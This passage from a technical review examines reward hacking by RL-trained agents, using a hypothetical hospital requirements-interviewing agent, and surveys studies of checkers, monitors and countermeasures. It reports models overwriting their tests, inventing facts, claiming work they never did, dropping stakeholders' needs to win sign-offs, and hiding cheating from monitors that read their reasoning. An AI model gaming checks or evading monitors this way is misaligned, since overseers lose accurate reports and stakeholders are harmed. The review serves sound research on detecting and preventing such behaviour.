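Even a perfectly stable gain would not rule out reward hacking, because different models may reward the same bad habit. At the hospital, a vague specification gives billing nothing to object to, whichever model plays that role. Replacing the judge wouldn't help either if the new judge used the same incomplete rubric, as with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three judges.

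Replacing GPT-4o with human raters is a more demanding test. The raters also preferred Yu and colleagues' final agent, but by a smaller margin. Adding relationship and knowledge terms to a reward based only on the goal raised the agent's GPT-4o score from 7.21 to 7.81 but its human score only from 5.80 to 5.89, so the improvement appeared mainly in GPT-4o's ratings.

A swap also reveals only what the experimenters measure. The reward in *SOTOPIA-RL* didn't cover secret-keeping. Over the full set of 90 scenarios, the secret-keeping score, where 0 is perfect, fell from −0.09 after imitation learning to −0.61 after training on all three rewarded qualities. After training on only one of the three, it was between −0.03 and −0.06. Perhaps confiding in the partner helps with all three, though nobody has tested this. An interviewer with that habit might tell the billing staff what a nurse had said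 in confidence.

### Removing the other parties

A more drastic change is to remove the other parties. If the agent scores about as well without their input, its score is a poor measure of how well it uses that input.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) provides a suitable test case, in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. They must settle five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, which total at most 100 for a deal, and a minimum total it will accept. Some parties want the project, some want restrictions on it and some oppose it. After 24 turns of discussion, the party proposing the project names a final deal.

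The deal counts as a success if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the party that funds the project. About 55 of the 720 deals qualify, so a random choice would succeed roughly 8% of the time. With the best prompts, GPT-4 agents reached a successful deal in 81% of games, but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. So in nearly half of all games, the deal counted as a success even though one party got less than its minimum. These agents were not being trained on the score, but if they had been, the rule would have given them no reason to satisfy the sixth party.

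Garcia, Hajkova and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, repeated the group negotiation experiment and added two versions in which a single agent, the proposer, works without communicating with the others. It must infer from the public rules what everyone else wants. In one version, it reasons once about an opening deal and immediately names a final one. In the other, it revises its own reasoning over six rounds. With GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-32B, the study's two best performers in the group negotiation, the single agent did about as well as the group in many scenarios.

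This means that a high success rate is weak evidence of skill at negotiating with five other parties, though it doesn't show that the agents ignored one another or made bad deals. The agents may be able to guess most of what they need from the game's descriptions, since anyone can guess that an environmental group wants environmental protection. An agent trained on this score could improve by getting better at guessing.

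Garcia and colleagues contrast their design with one in which the agents don't talk. Each agent in turn adjusts a deal to suit its own secret scores and passes it on, so private information still shapes the deal. Running both versions would help separate the value of conversation from the value of knowing what the others want.

At the hospital, the equivalent is an agent that writes the specification without interviewing anyone. Suppose it guesses six of the 12 needs, such as password protection, and finds eight when it can interview people. It then scores 67% for needs, but the interviews added only two of the six that it couldn't guess. If training raises the number it finds to nine without interviews and 10 with them, most of the improvement comes from learning what simulated hospitals usually need. To prevent this, the designers could vary the needs between simulations so that the project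 description doesn't predict them.

A large gap between the two conditions shows that the agent depends on the conversation, but it doesn't show that the agent's success is real, because an agent that flatters departments into signing depends on it too.

### Scripted agents that do no work

A short script can test the checker without a trained agent by submitting something worthless. If the script scores well, so could an agent that learned to do the same.

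The main example is a company's account of its own products. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, an undated article by Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues, describes audits at Centific, which sells training environments. One task was to check the margins in a set of pricing sheets against contracts and report what was wrong. A scripted agent written to do the task properly made 75 tool calls. Another made none and submitted a paragraph claiming that it had completed and verified everything. The second script received full marks on four lines of the rubric, and the first got zero on three of those four.

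The cheating script reportedly beat the correct one on 13 of 16 tasks. It won 14 rubric lines, and on all of them the judge read what the agent had written but did not check what it had changed in the company's systems. In a separate case, a script that made random tool calls got a perfect mark on one heavily weighted line. Its total was only 0.232, so anyone reading just the totals would have missed the fault.

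Mukherji and colleagues publish no transcripts or data for these tests, and Centific has a commercial interest in persuading customers that environments need auditing. The mechanism is still credible, because controlled experiments have found judges that accept unsupported claims.

A correct script can also lose for reasons unrelated to the rubric. In another of the company's audits, the judge received only the first 600 characters of each answer, and the scores changed when the limit rose to 2,000. Such a cutoff may remove the findings from a thorough report but leave a short paragraph of false claims intact. A program can also break the correct script by changing data the script relies on. Before blaming the rubric, a team should confirm that the correct script still finishes the task and that the judge receives its whole answer.

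The checker in the 12-needs example fails this kind of test. A script could fill in the headings and name the three departments without interviewing anyone. If all three departments signed the result, the script would outscore the careful agent, as the vague agent did.

Centific's remedy is to score the state of the systems after the attempt and to give a false claim of work a lower score than no claim. An interview leaves only a transcript, but a program could still check some claims against it. For example, if the specification states that the nurses accepted a rule for emergencies, the program could look for the turn where they accepted it.

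Scripts can show that a checker is exploitable, but not whether any agent has exploited it. Teams can run them before training starts, though they cover only the tricks someone thought to write. A checker that rejects an empty document may still give too much credit to a padded one.

### Renaming things without changing the problem

A solution to the real problem should still work after changes that don't affect the problem's logic. Helff and colleagues' stricter test for the train puzzles therefore applies a model's finished rule to a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names. This catches disguised lists of names as well as plain ones. In one puzzle, GPT-5 submitted what looked like a general rule about the cars a train carries, and a person skimming the answers might have accepted it, but it consisted of the identification codes of individual cars.

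Helff and colleagues used the test to compare models at different stages of training. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer period of reinforcement learning in the same setup, took 13. In the researchers' own training run with the weak checker, the two scores separated near update 250 and were about 3.5 points apart by update 500, out of a maximum reward of 10. The OLMo comparison is only suggestive because 13 is a small number, but the training run shows that repeated testing can locate roughly when a model begins to rely on a shortcut.

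The idea is harder to apply to interviews. The train test checks one finished answer twice, so only the names can cause a difference. An interviewing agent has to conduct a new interview in the changed hospital, and two interviews will differ even under identical conditions. The test therefore needs many repetitions of both versions.

The changes must also not make the task harder. A team might rename the wards, rearrange the order in which departments appear, or have billing demand the immediate transfers while the nurses want approval first. Renaming is harmless, but the last change could make the case less natural and so harder. A fall in the score might then reflect confusion instead of a learned shortcut. If the untrained model's score falls by the same amount, the change probably made the task harder for models in general.

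Passing the test rules out little besides a dependence on particular names or positions. A specification that is padded with common hospital features, or too vague for anyone to object to, will pass under any renaming.

### Checking requirements against a list

The most direct test compares the requirements the agent recovered with those it should have recovered. *Take It from Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to coding agents that take over a project partway through. The agent reads the project's past messages and a new request, then has to work out which requirements currently apply, given that later messages may have changed or cancelled earlier ones.

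The researchers divided the messages from 44 projects into "requirement atoms", each a complete requirement that can change independently of the others. At 349 points in these projects, they recorded which requirements applied. A language-model judge decides whether one of the agent's statements means the same as a requirement on the list. A program then pairs statements with requirements one to one, so a vague statement like "transfers must be safe and timely" can get credit for only one requirement.

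For requests that the agent has enough information to carry out, the score is

$$\text{PostState} = \frac{2\sum_{r \in M} s_r}{|\hat{R}| + |R|}$$

where R is the true list, R̂ is the agent's list, M is the set of matched pairs, and s_r, between 0 and 1, measures how accurately the agent described requirement r. Both missing and invented requirements lower the score. The table applies it to three specifications for the hospital, assuming that every matched need is accurate:

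| Specification | Needs found (of 12) | Total listed | Coverage | PostState |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Vague | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Padded | 10 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Coverage alone can't distinguish the careful specification from the padded one. PostState puts the padded one last, slightly below the vague one.

None of the models Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced a completely correct list of requirements for any request that it had enough information to carry out. This was incompetence rather than reward hacking, because nobody had trained the models against the score. Wang and colleagues then gave the models the correct requirements and asked them to implement the changes in 37 cases. On average, 96.4% of the resulting projects passed a basic validity check and 91.0% kept the older requirements that the tests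 covered, but only 9.0% passed the test for the new request. Comparing the two stages shows whether an agent failed to understand the requirements or failed to implement them.

Those figures also show the danger of partial reward. Every project passed the validity check and the test of older requirements before the agent touched it. An agent that returned the project unchanged would therefore pass two of the three checks, for an average of 66.7%. The real agents averaged 65.5%, even when given the correct requirements. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a delivery as complete only if it passes all three checks.

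The test of whether an agent correctly decides to ask for clarification has a similar weakness. In 312 of the 349 cases, the agent had enough information to proceed, so an agent that never asks makes the right decision 89% of the time. The researchers report this figure for comparison, along with separate results for cases with and without enough information.

An agent can score low on this test without having drifted, because the judge may miss a match when the agent used different words, or the list itself may contain mistakes. Four people reviewed the lists, and each project had two independent reviews. The agents worked from written records and had no simulated stakeholder to question, so the study measures how well they recover requirements from documents, not how well they interview. The score pools all the requirements, so a gain for one stakeholder could hide a loss for another.

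### A procedure for the 12 needs

Nobody has yet run these tests together on an agent that serves several stakeholders with conflicting needs. In the 12-needs example, a team could run them because it wrote the needs and knows which department has each one. The agent would train on the original checker, which rewards format, sign-offs and naming every department.

Before training, the team runs a careful script, an empty script, and a script that falsely claims agreement. If the empty script or the false one outscores the careful one, the team repairs the checker. Suppose the team instead trains the agent without making that repair. It saves a copy of the agent every 100 updates and has each copy conduct 100 interviews in simulated hospitals where the agent never trains.

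The team plots each part of the reward separately, along with several held-out measures. It counts the needs that came up in the interviews and, separately, those in the specification, divided by department. It also records how often the specification describes the conflict over transfers or a compromise that both departments accepted. The results below are invented:

| Average per interview | Update 0 | Update 100 | Update 200 | Update 300 |
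|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: format | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward: naming | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reward: sign-offs | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| **Total reward** | **0.60** | **0.80** | **0.88** | **0.97** |
| Needs raised in interviews (of 12) | 7.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Nurses' needs in specification (of 4) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Billing's needs in specification (of 4) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
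| IT security's needs in specification (of 4) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| **All needs in specification** | **6.0** | **8.5** | **6.5** | **4.0** |
| Conflict exposed or settled | 30% | 55% | 30% | 5% |

Training works up to update 100. Most of the extra reward comes from format and naming, but the agent also records more needs from every department. After that, format and naming are at their maximum, and the reward rises only because more departments sign. Meanwhile, the specification loses more than half its needs, and the conflict almost disappears from it. The total reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this decline.

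The main problem is that the agent leaves out needs it hears in the interviews. At update 300, departments still raise 8.9 needs on average, nearly as many as before, but the agent writes down only 4.0. If it had merely become worse at asking questions, it would hear fewer needs. Leaving them out fits an agent that has learned to avoid objections. The losses are also uneven, with billing keeping about two thirds of the needs it had at update 100, and the nurses and IT security keeping less than 40%.

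At update 200, the specification still contains more needs than it did before training. A team that compared only the first and latest versions would report success and miss the decline since update 100.

One hundred interviews per copy are enough to detect the fall from 55% to 30% in how often the conflict appears, which is about 3.7 standard errors. With 20 interviews per copy, the same fall would be only about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. Repeating the training run would show whether the decline happens reliably.

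To find the cause, the team would then test the copies from updates 100 and 300 with different models playing the departments. If the later copy still gets more signatures and still leaves out needs that the earlier copy included, the habit doesn't depend on one simulator. If its lead in signatures disappears, the agent has probably adapted to the original departments. A second judge, or a person, should also check a sample of specifications in case the later copy expresses the same needs in words that the first judge fails to match.

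The held-out measures are useful only while they stay separate from training. If the team picks the copy that records the most needs, or changes the reward until that number improves, it has begun to optimise the measure and would need another set of simulated hospitals, with different needs and conflicts, for the final test. Experimenters can make the same kind of comparison in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes, by training on an observed reward and recording a hidden one. A real hospital has no complete list of needs to hide, so the departments would have to review the specification together and use the software before anyone could tell which needs it had missed.

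## Trials of countermeasures

If a team finds that its agent leaves out stakeholders' needs in order to win signatures, it could change the reward, monitor for bad attempts during training, or change the agent's instructions. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on coding and medical questions with one user or none. Only one of the training trials below, on agents that guard a principal's secrets, sets the agent against another party, and none has three or more stakeholders.

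### Deductions and vetoes

Designers who know which trick an agent uses can deduct points for it. Tarek and Beheshti (*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, 2025) did this with two 3-billion-parameter models that answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The models had to reason in one marked section and answer in another. In some attempts, they put the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or reasoned before that section began.

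The composite reward gives 1 for a correct answer. It deducts half of a similarity score if the reasoning closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and a fixed amount if too much text comes before the reasoning. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 still earns 0.6, while an honest wrong answer earns 0.

| Model | Questions | Violations without deductions | Violations with deductions | Change in accuracy |
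|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% to 40% |
| Qwen | Different test | 45% | 20% | 19% to 19% |
| Llama | Same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% to 42% |
| Llama | Different test | 32% | 36% | 20% to 15% |

Each test had 200 questions, so only Qwen's reductions in violations are clearly larger than chance would explain. The program that counts violations uses the same kind of phrase list and length limit as the reward, so a model that had only learned to reword its giveaway sentence would appear to have improved. The method needs few resources and no labelled examples, but it covers only the two tricks its designers had already seen.

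A veto cancels the credit for an attempt that contains a serious fault, so good work elsewhere in the attempt can't make up for the fault. The best evidence for vetoes comes from Zhang and colleagues' office agent, which served one person at a time. Its training stabilised only after they added a veto on malformed tool calls, but they had already shortened the attempts, which may also have helped.

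Early in training, an agent may commit a fault in every attempt. If that fault triggers a veto, all the attempts get the same score and the agent learns nothing from them. A veto therefore suits faults that the agent can already avoid some of the time.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to single steps. Its agents repair software and carry out tasks in a command-line terminal, and the tasks involve no stakeholders. An attempt earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. A second score depends on whether the agent met the goal of each stage of its plan, and a language-model judge decides whether some of those goals were met. An agent that had to show repeated attempts at a fix could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times.

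To stop this, Wang and colleagues added programs that flag repeated, empty and placeholder commands. A flag can lower a step's reward, but a step without a flag gains nothing. The published formula gives these rewards for a single step:

| Attempt | Stage's goal | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Met | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Succeeded | Not met | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failed | Met | −0.8 | −1.0 |
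| Failed | Not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A flagged step in a successful attempt loses all its credit, while the other steps keep theirs. Meeting a stage's goal can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one, which limits what an agent can gain by fooling the judge. Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining reward lacks this protection, since the rewards for correct format and consistency can together outweigh the whole surplus. The stage scores and flags apply only when no attempt in a group succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups, the outcome alone determines the reward.

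After 30 updates, a 9-billion-parameter agent trained with the flags solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, compared with 49.4% for an agent trained without them and 44.0% for the untrained model. Repeated commands almost vanished in the agent trained with the flags, but rose by two thirds from the untrained model's level in the other agent. The fall is unsurprising because the reward directly penalises repeated commands. The higher test score is better evidence that the flags help, although Wang and colleagues do not report how much the results for this comparison varied between runs. Computing the flags takes little processing, but the full training of the 9-billion-parameter model used 64 high-end processors for 160 hours.

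A penalty-only check is useful where an agent could otherwise get credit by repeating itself. The hospital's checker in the first example gives 0.2 for asking each department five questions, and an agent can get this credit by asking one question in five ways. A check that only deducted points for repeated questions would offer no such reward, though the agent might learn to reword a question just enough to avoid the deduction.

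Bergemann and colleagues proposed a penalty for losing deals but didn't test it in their experiment. Liu and colleagues used a similar penalty, but their results don't isolate its effect.

### Protecting a principal's secrets

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist misleading claims from outsiders and to avoid helping the wrong party, for example by telling a buyer the seller's lowest price. Their dataset has 10,298 cases in areas such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice. Each case has one principal, and the cases about secrets also have one opponent.

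For secrets, the reward is

$$R = U - 0.5L$$

where U, between 0 and 1, measures progress on the principal's task. L, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the principal's private information that the opponent can work out from the agent's reply, with more damaging facts weighted more heavily. Suppose a tenant's agent must protect a maximum rent (weight 3) and a moving date (weight 1). If a reply gives away only the rent, L is 0.75. Refusing to say anything useful earns 0, while completing the task and leaking everything earns 0.5, so silence is not an easy way to a high reward.

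The opponent is a language model that doesn't learn during training. It sees the conversation but not the principal's private record, and it tries to reconstruct the private facts. A judge then compares its guesses with the record. When Huang and colleagues removed the opponent's guesses and had the judge compare the replies directly with the list of secrets, the trained agent leaked 22.6 percentage points more.

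For misleading claims, the agent must choose among options after reading both sound and manipulated evidence. The reward is

$$R = -1 + 1.5D + 0.5F$$

where D is 1 for the decision that the sound evidence supports and 0 for any other, and F is how well the sound evidence supports the agent's stated reasons. The best-argued wrong decision earns −0.5, and a correct decision without any supported reason earns 0.5. Good arguments can therefore never make up for a wrong decision.

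| Model | Private information leaked | Progress on task | Correct decisions | Support for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% to 19.0% | 52.5% to 59.5% | 53.7% to 65.7% | 62.0% to 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% to 5.6% | 58.1% to 62.8% | 58.6% to 71.3% | 70.6% to 98.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% to 13.0% | 51.5% to 62.5% | 51.6% to 80.5% | 46.3% to 95.4% |

The figures for trained models are averages over three runs, scored by a different judge from the one that supplied the rewards. The last column overstates the improvement because an agent can raise this score by leaving out its weaker reasons. Trained models gave fewer reasons, and between 15% and 23% of their replies gave only one. Huang and colleagues report that support also improved when they counted only correct decisions, so brevity doesn't explain all of the improvement.

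Qwen kept 86.5% of its reduction in leaks and Llama kept 82.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not an opponent in training. This is good evidence that they hadn't just learned to confuse one opponent. On PrincipalBench, an independent test of loyalty, the trained Qwen model's rate of harm to the principal fell from 41.7% to 12.0%, but its rate of leaks fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%. That is a small change for a failure that the training targeted, although the rate was already low and PrincipalBench may define leaks differently.

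Each measurement also covers a single reply, so it might miss a price limit that ten careful replies reveal together but none reveals alone. Training takes a moderate amount of computation, since every reply in the secret-keeping task requires guesses from an opponent and scores from a judge. The two goals also competed. A Qwen model trained only to keep secrets earned 0.62 on that task, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on both.

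Agents trained to keep secrets might start to lie instead. Huang and colleagues sampled 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents, which were rewarded only for profit during training, became less honest. The settings differ too much to attribute the different results to the reward, but rewarding discretion apparently does not have to make an agent dishonest.

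### Penalising or filtering attempts

A monitor is a model that looks for signs of hacking in each attempt. When it flags an attempt, training can either deduct points or discard the attempt. In the first hospital example, the scores were 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the 0.9 went to a padded specification. If the monitor flags that specification and training discards it, the advantages of the other three are about +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. If training instead deducts a full point, the four advantages are about −1.6, +0.9, +0.9 and −0.2. Both methods now reinforce the specification with the emergency rule, but only the deduction teaches the agent to avoid padding.

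Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared such methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, running each experiment ten times. In a coding task, the model could overwrite the tests it had to pass. In a medical task, a patient suggested a diagnosis, and the model could earn half credit by agreeing with a wrong one. When writing short biographies, it could earn a higher score by inventing facts. The medical task resembles an interviewer that agrees with whatever billing says, and the biography task resembles padding a specification with plausible features, but neither task had more than one user.

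The trials used two kinds of monitor. One was a language-model judge that read the output, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Simply penalising flagged attempts did not work well. In the coding task, the model still learned to overwrite the tests in most runs. Models can learn to hack in ways that a monitor misses, so the monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its usefulness during training.

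The researchers then made the monitors flag more attempts and replaced some of the hard tasks with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and they discarded the attempts that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a monitor:

| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
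| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, the improved probe and the improved judge each reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Only the probe reduced performance, by 1.2 points. In the biography task, the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, which probably explains why it helped so little.

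Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers. Discarding attempts had no advantage over penalizing them when the monitor was a judge.

Easier tasks reduced hacking even without a monitor. The model learned to hack in every unmonitored run on the hardest set of coding problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. The reward scheme may explain this. A correct solution earns 3.5, and code that only compiles earns 0.5. If a monitor judges 90% of attempts correctly and deducts 3 from each one it flags, the researchers estimate that a hack earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt by a model that can solve 35% of the problems earns about 1.25. On the same assumptions, hacking earns more once the model solves fewer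 than about 20%. An interviewer that is still bad at finding needs could similarly earn more by writing something vague, even with a good monitor.

Reviewing work before delivery is an alternative to intervening in training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that review by the coding agent itself or by a separate agent reduced hacks in delivered code. The separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. The study had several agents working together, but no stakeholders with needs of their own.

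### Using the model's internal activity

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used the model's internal activity without first collecting examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took a shortcut. In one pair, the speaker raises the results of a satisfaction survey by priming the participants in the first sentence and tries to give them a good experience in the second. They took the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut direction", then measured how far the model's activity during each coding attempt lay in that direction.

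In their experiment, two small models could rewrite the tests for their own code, as in the coding task above. The most successful version of the method changes an attempt's reward r to

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)$$

when z, its shortcut score relative to the group's average, is positive. The function σ rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength. The table compares this method with others. It gives the rate of hacking when the trained model could still rewrite the tests, and the share of coding problems it solved when it could not:

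| Training | Phi: hacked | Phi: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppress shortcut activity during attempts | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Deduct in proportion to z | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Scale the reward by the formula | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
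| Loophole closed, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

At the strength Wu and Tang used, α = 2, the formula is much harsher than the discount they describe. The multiplier is negative whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then above 0.5. A hack that would have earned 3.5 gets about −1.6 if z is 1. An honest solution with an above-average shortcut score also loses its whole reward. The negative multiplier may explain why Phi's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1, where the multiplier stays positive, to 2. Surprisingly, the penalty did little harm when there was no loophole, since Phi solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

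The method adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which teams that rent a model through an online service usually lack. A judge with a general prompt reduced hacking almost as much. Closing the loophole reduced it far more than either, as the bottom row shows, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests would generally be simpler. A hospital can't close its loophole this way because the missing needs are not a matter of permissions. It is also unclear whether vague writing would register as a shortcut inside the model.

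### Changes to the learning method

The gridworld experiments of 2026 were less successful. Researchers trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on an observed reward and recorded a hidden reward that measured what they wanted. They tried three countermeasures: finer credit assignment, which gives individual steps their own credit; prompts that encouraged exploration; and entropy regularisation, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. None closed the gap between the two rewards.

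This negative result makes sense because none of the three changes necessarily gives the agent information about the hidden reward. An agent that explores more may just find better ways to raise the observed reward. Wang and colleagues also gave steps their own credit and got better results, but their step scores contained new information about the work, such as whether a command was a pointless repeat. A gridworld is very different from an interview, so the negative result is only a warning that better learning from the hospital's original score may produce vague specifications that are more polished.

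### Changing the instructions

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested them on existing models without further training. Their eight settings include a sales agent that could record invalid sales to reach its quota and a customer-service agent that could send its rating link only to friendly customers. The agents dealt with one simulated customer at a time.

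Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced its rate in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely exploited anything even without the instruction. Exploits fell nearly to zero in the sales setting and by less in coding. The researchers expect less benefit in real use because their instructions named the exploit being tested, and nobody knows every exploit in advance.

The researchers also gave the models permission to decline impossible tasks. In one setting, an agent had to summarise several articles, and some models invented a summary for a file that was empty. When the prompt told them to skip any task they couldn't solve, the exploit rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%. This option worked less well in coding. Averaged over the three settings that contained an impossible task, it considerably reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but made no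 difference or slightly increased exploits by other developers' models.

Prohibiting a behaviour is less reliable when training still rewards it. In one part of their study, Hu and colleagues told four models about three ways to cheat on a coding test, then trained them on that test. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. The models' written reasoning often omitted the cheating or presented it as legitimate, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning could miss it.

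Huang and colleagues also compared instructions with training. A prompt asking the model to reason about loyalty cut Llama's leaks from 37.0% to 19.3%, about half the reduction that training achieved. The same prompt had almost no effect on Marin's leaks. It raised Qwen's correct decisions to 73.2%, compared with 65.7% after training. A team can try such a prompt in an afternoon, so it makes sense to test one before training.

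Inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses training prompts that allow the shortcut, or even request it, rather than prohibit it. That instruction is absent in normal use. The method is meant to teach the model to take the shortcut when told to, rather than as a general habit.

The method has reduced hacking in models trained to imitate examples. In a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, it has also limited how far hacking leads to other bad behaviour. But it has not reliably prevented the hacking itself in reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In some runs the model hacked little after training, while in others it learned the hack almost completely, and the most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. Designers also need to know roughly which shortcut to permit. For the hospital, they could tell the agent during training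 that a vague specification is fine, but the agent might then become vague in normal use too.

### Remedies for a requirements agent

None of these trials involved an agent that interviews stakeholders about their requirements. Remedies for faults that leave evidence in the transcript should transfer most easily. A program can deduct points when the agent repeats a question, and a veto can cancel the credit if the specification claims that the nurses accepted a rule but the interview shows no such agreement. The agent could also be allowed to mark a conflict as unresolved, much as the summarising agents could skip the empty file. This helps only if the checker accepts the entry, because under the original rule the agent loses billing's signature when it describes a conflict openly.

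Missing needs are harder to deal with. Suppose the checker in the 12-needs example deducts 0.05 for each need that a department mentioned but the specification leaves out. The table compares this with deducting 0.05 for every missing need on the designers' hidden list:

| Specification | Needs heard | Needs recorded | Original score | Deduct for needs heard but omitted | Deduct for all missing needs |
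|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Vague, after a long interview | 9 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Vague, after a short interview | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With the deduction for omitted needs, the careful specification scores higher than the one that ignored most of the interview. But the deduction also gives the agent a reason to hear as little as possible, and a vague specification written after a short interview still gets full marks. Deducting for every missing need avoids this problem but works only in simulation. It is also equivalent to rewarding each need found, except for a constant that GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average. A penalty-only check therefore helps against repeated actions but makes no difference when the check covers a fixed list.

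Monitors would probably work better against padding than against vagueness, because judges can point to a chat feature that no department requested but are poor at noticing what a document lacks. Starting with easier interviews may help more. An agent could first practise on departments that state their needs plainly, then meet ones that mention emergencies when they hear about billing's plans. This would give it a chance to earn rewards by honest interviewing before vagueness becomes the easier way to score.

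Only half of the *Loyal Agents* method, checking claims against evidence, clearly suits the hospital. If billing claims that the law requires its approval for every transfer, the agent should check for sound evidence before writing this into the specification. Keeping secrets is more complicated, because the agent has to tell each department enough about the others' demands to reveal conflicts. An agent trained to treat the nurses as its principal and billing as an opponent might hide the information that would lead them to agree on an emergency rule. With several principals, designers would have to decide which facts each department has agreed to share, and the published reward cannot represent that.

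Two remedies from earlier experiments are closer to this setting. Training with more varied or realistic simulated users helped agents that served one person at a time, and scoring each person's satisfaction separately from the weight given to it improved plans for groups of travellers. Neither has been tried in interviews where several departments have conflicting needs. A first trial could train two copies of the interviewer in the same simulated hospitals, one with the deduction for all missing needs and one without. The copies should be compared on a measure that neither trains on, such as how often the specification records the dispute over transfers or a compromise that both departments accepted.
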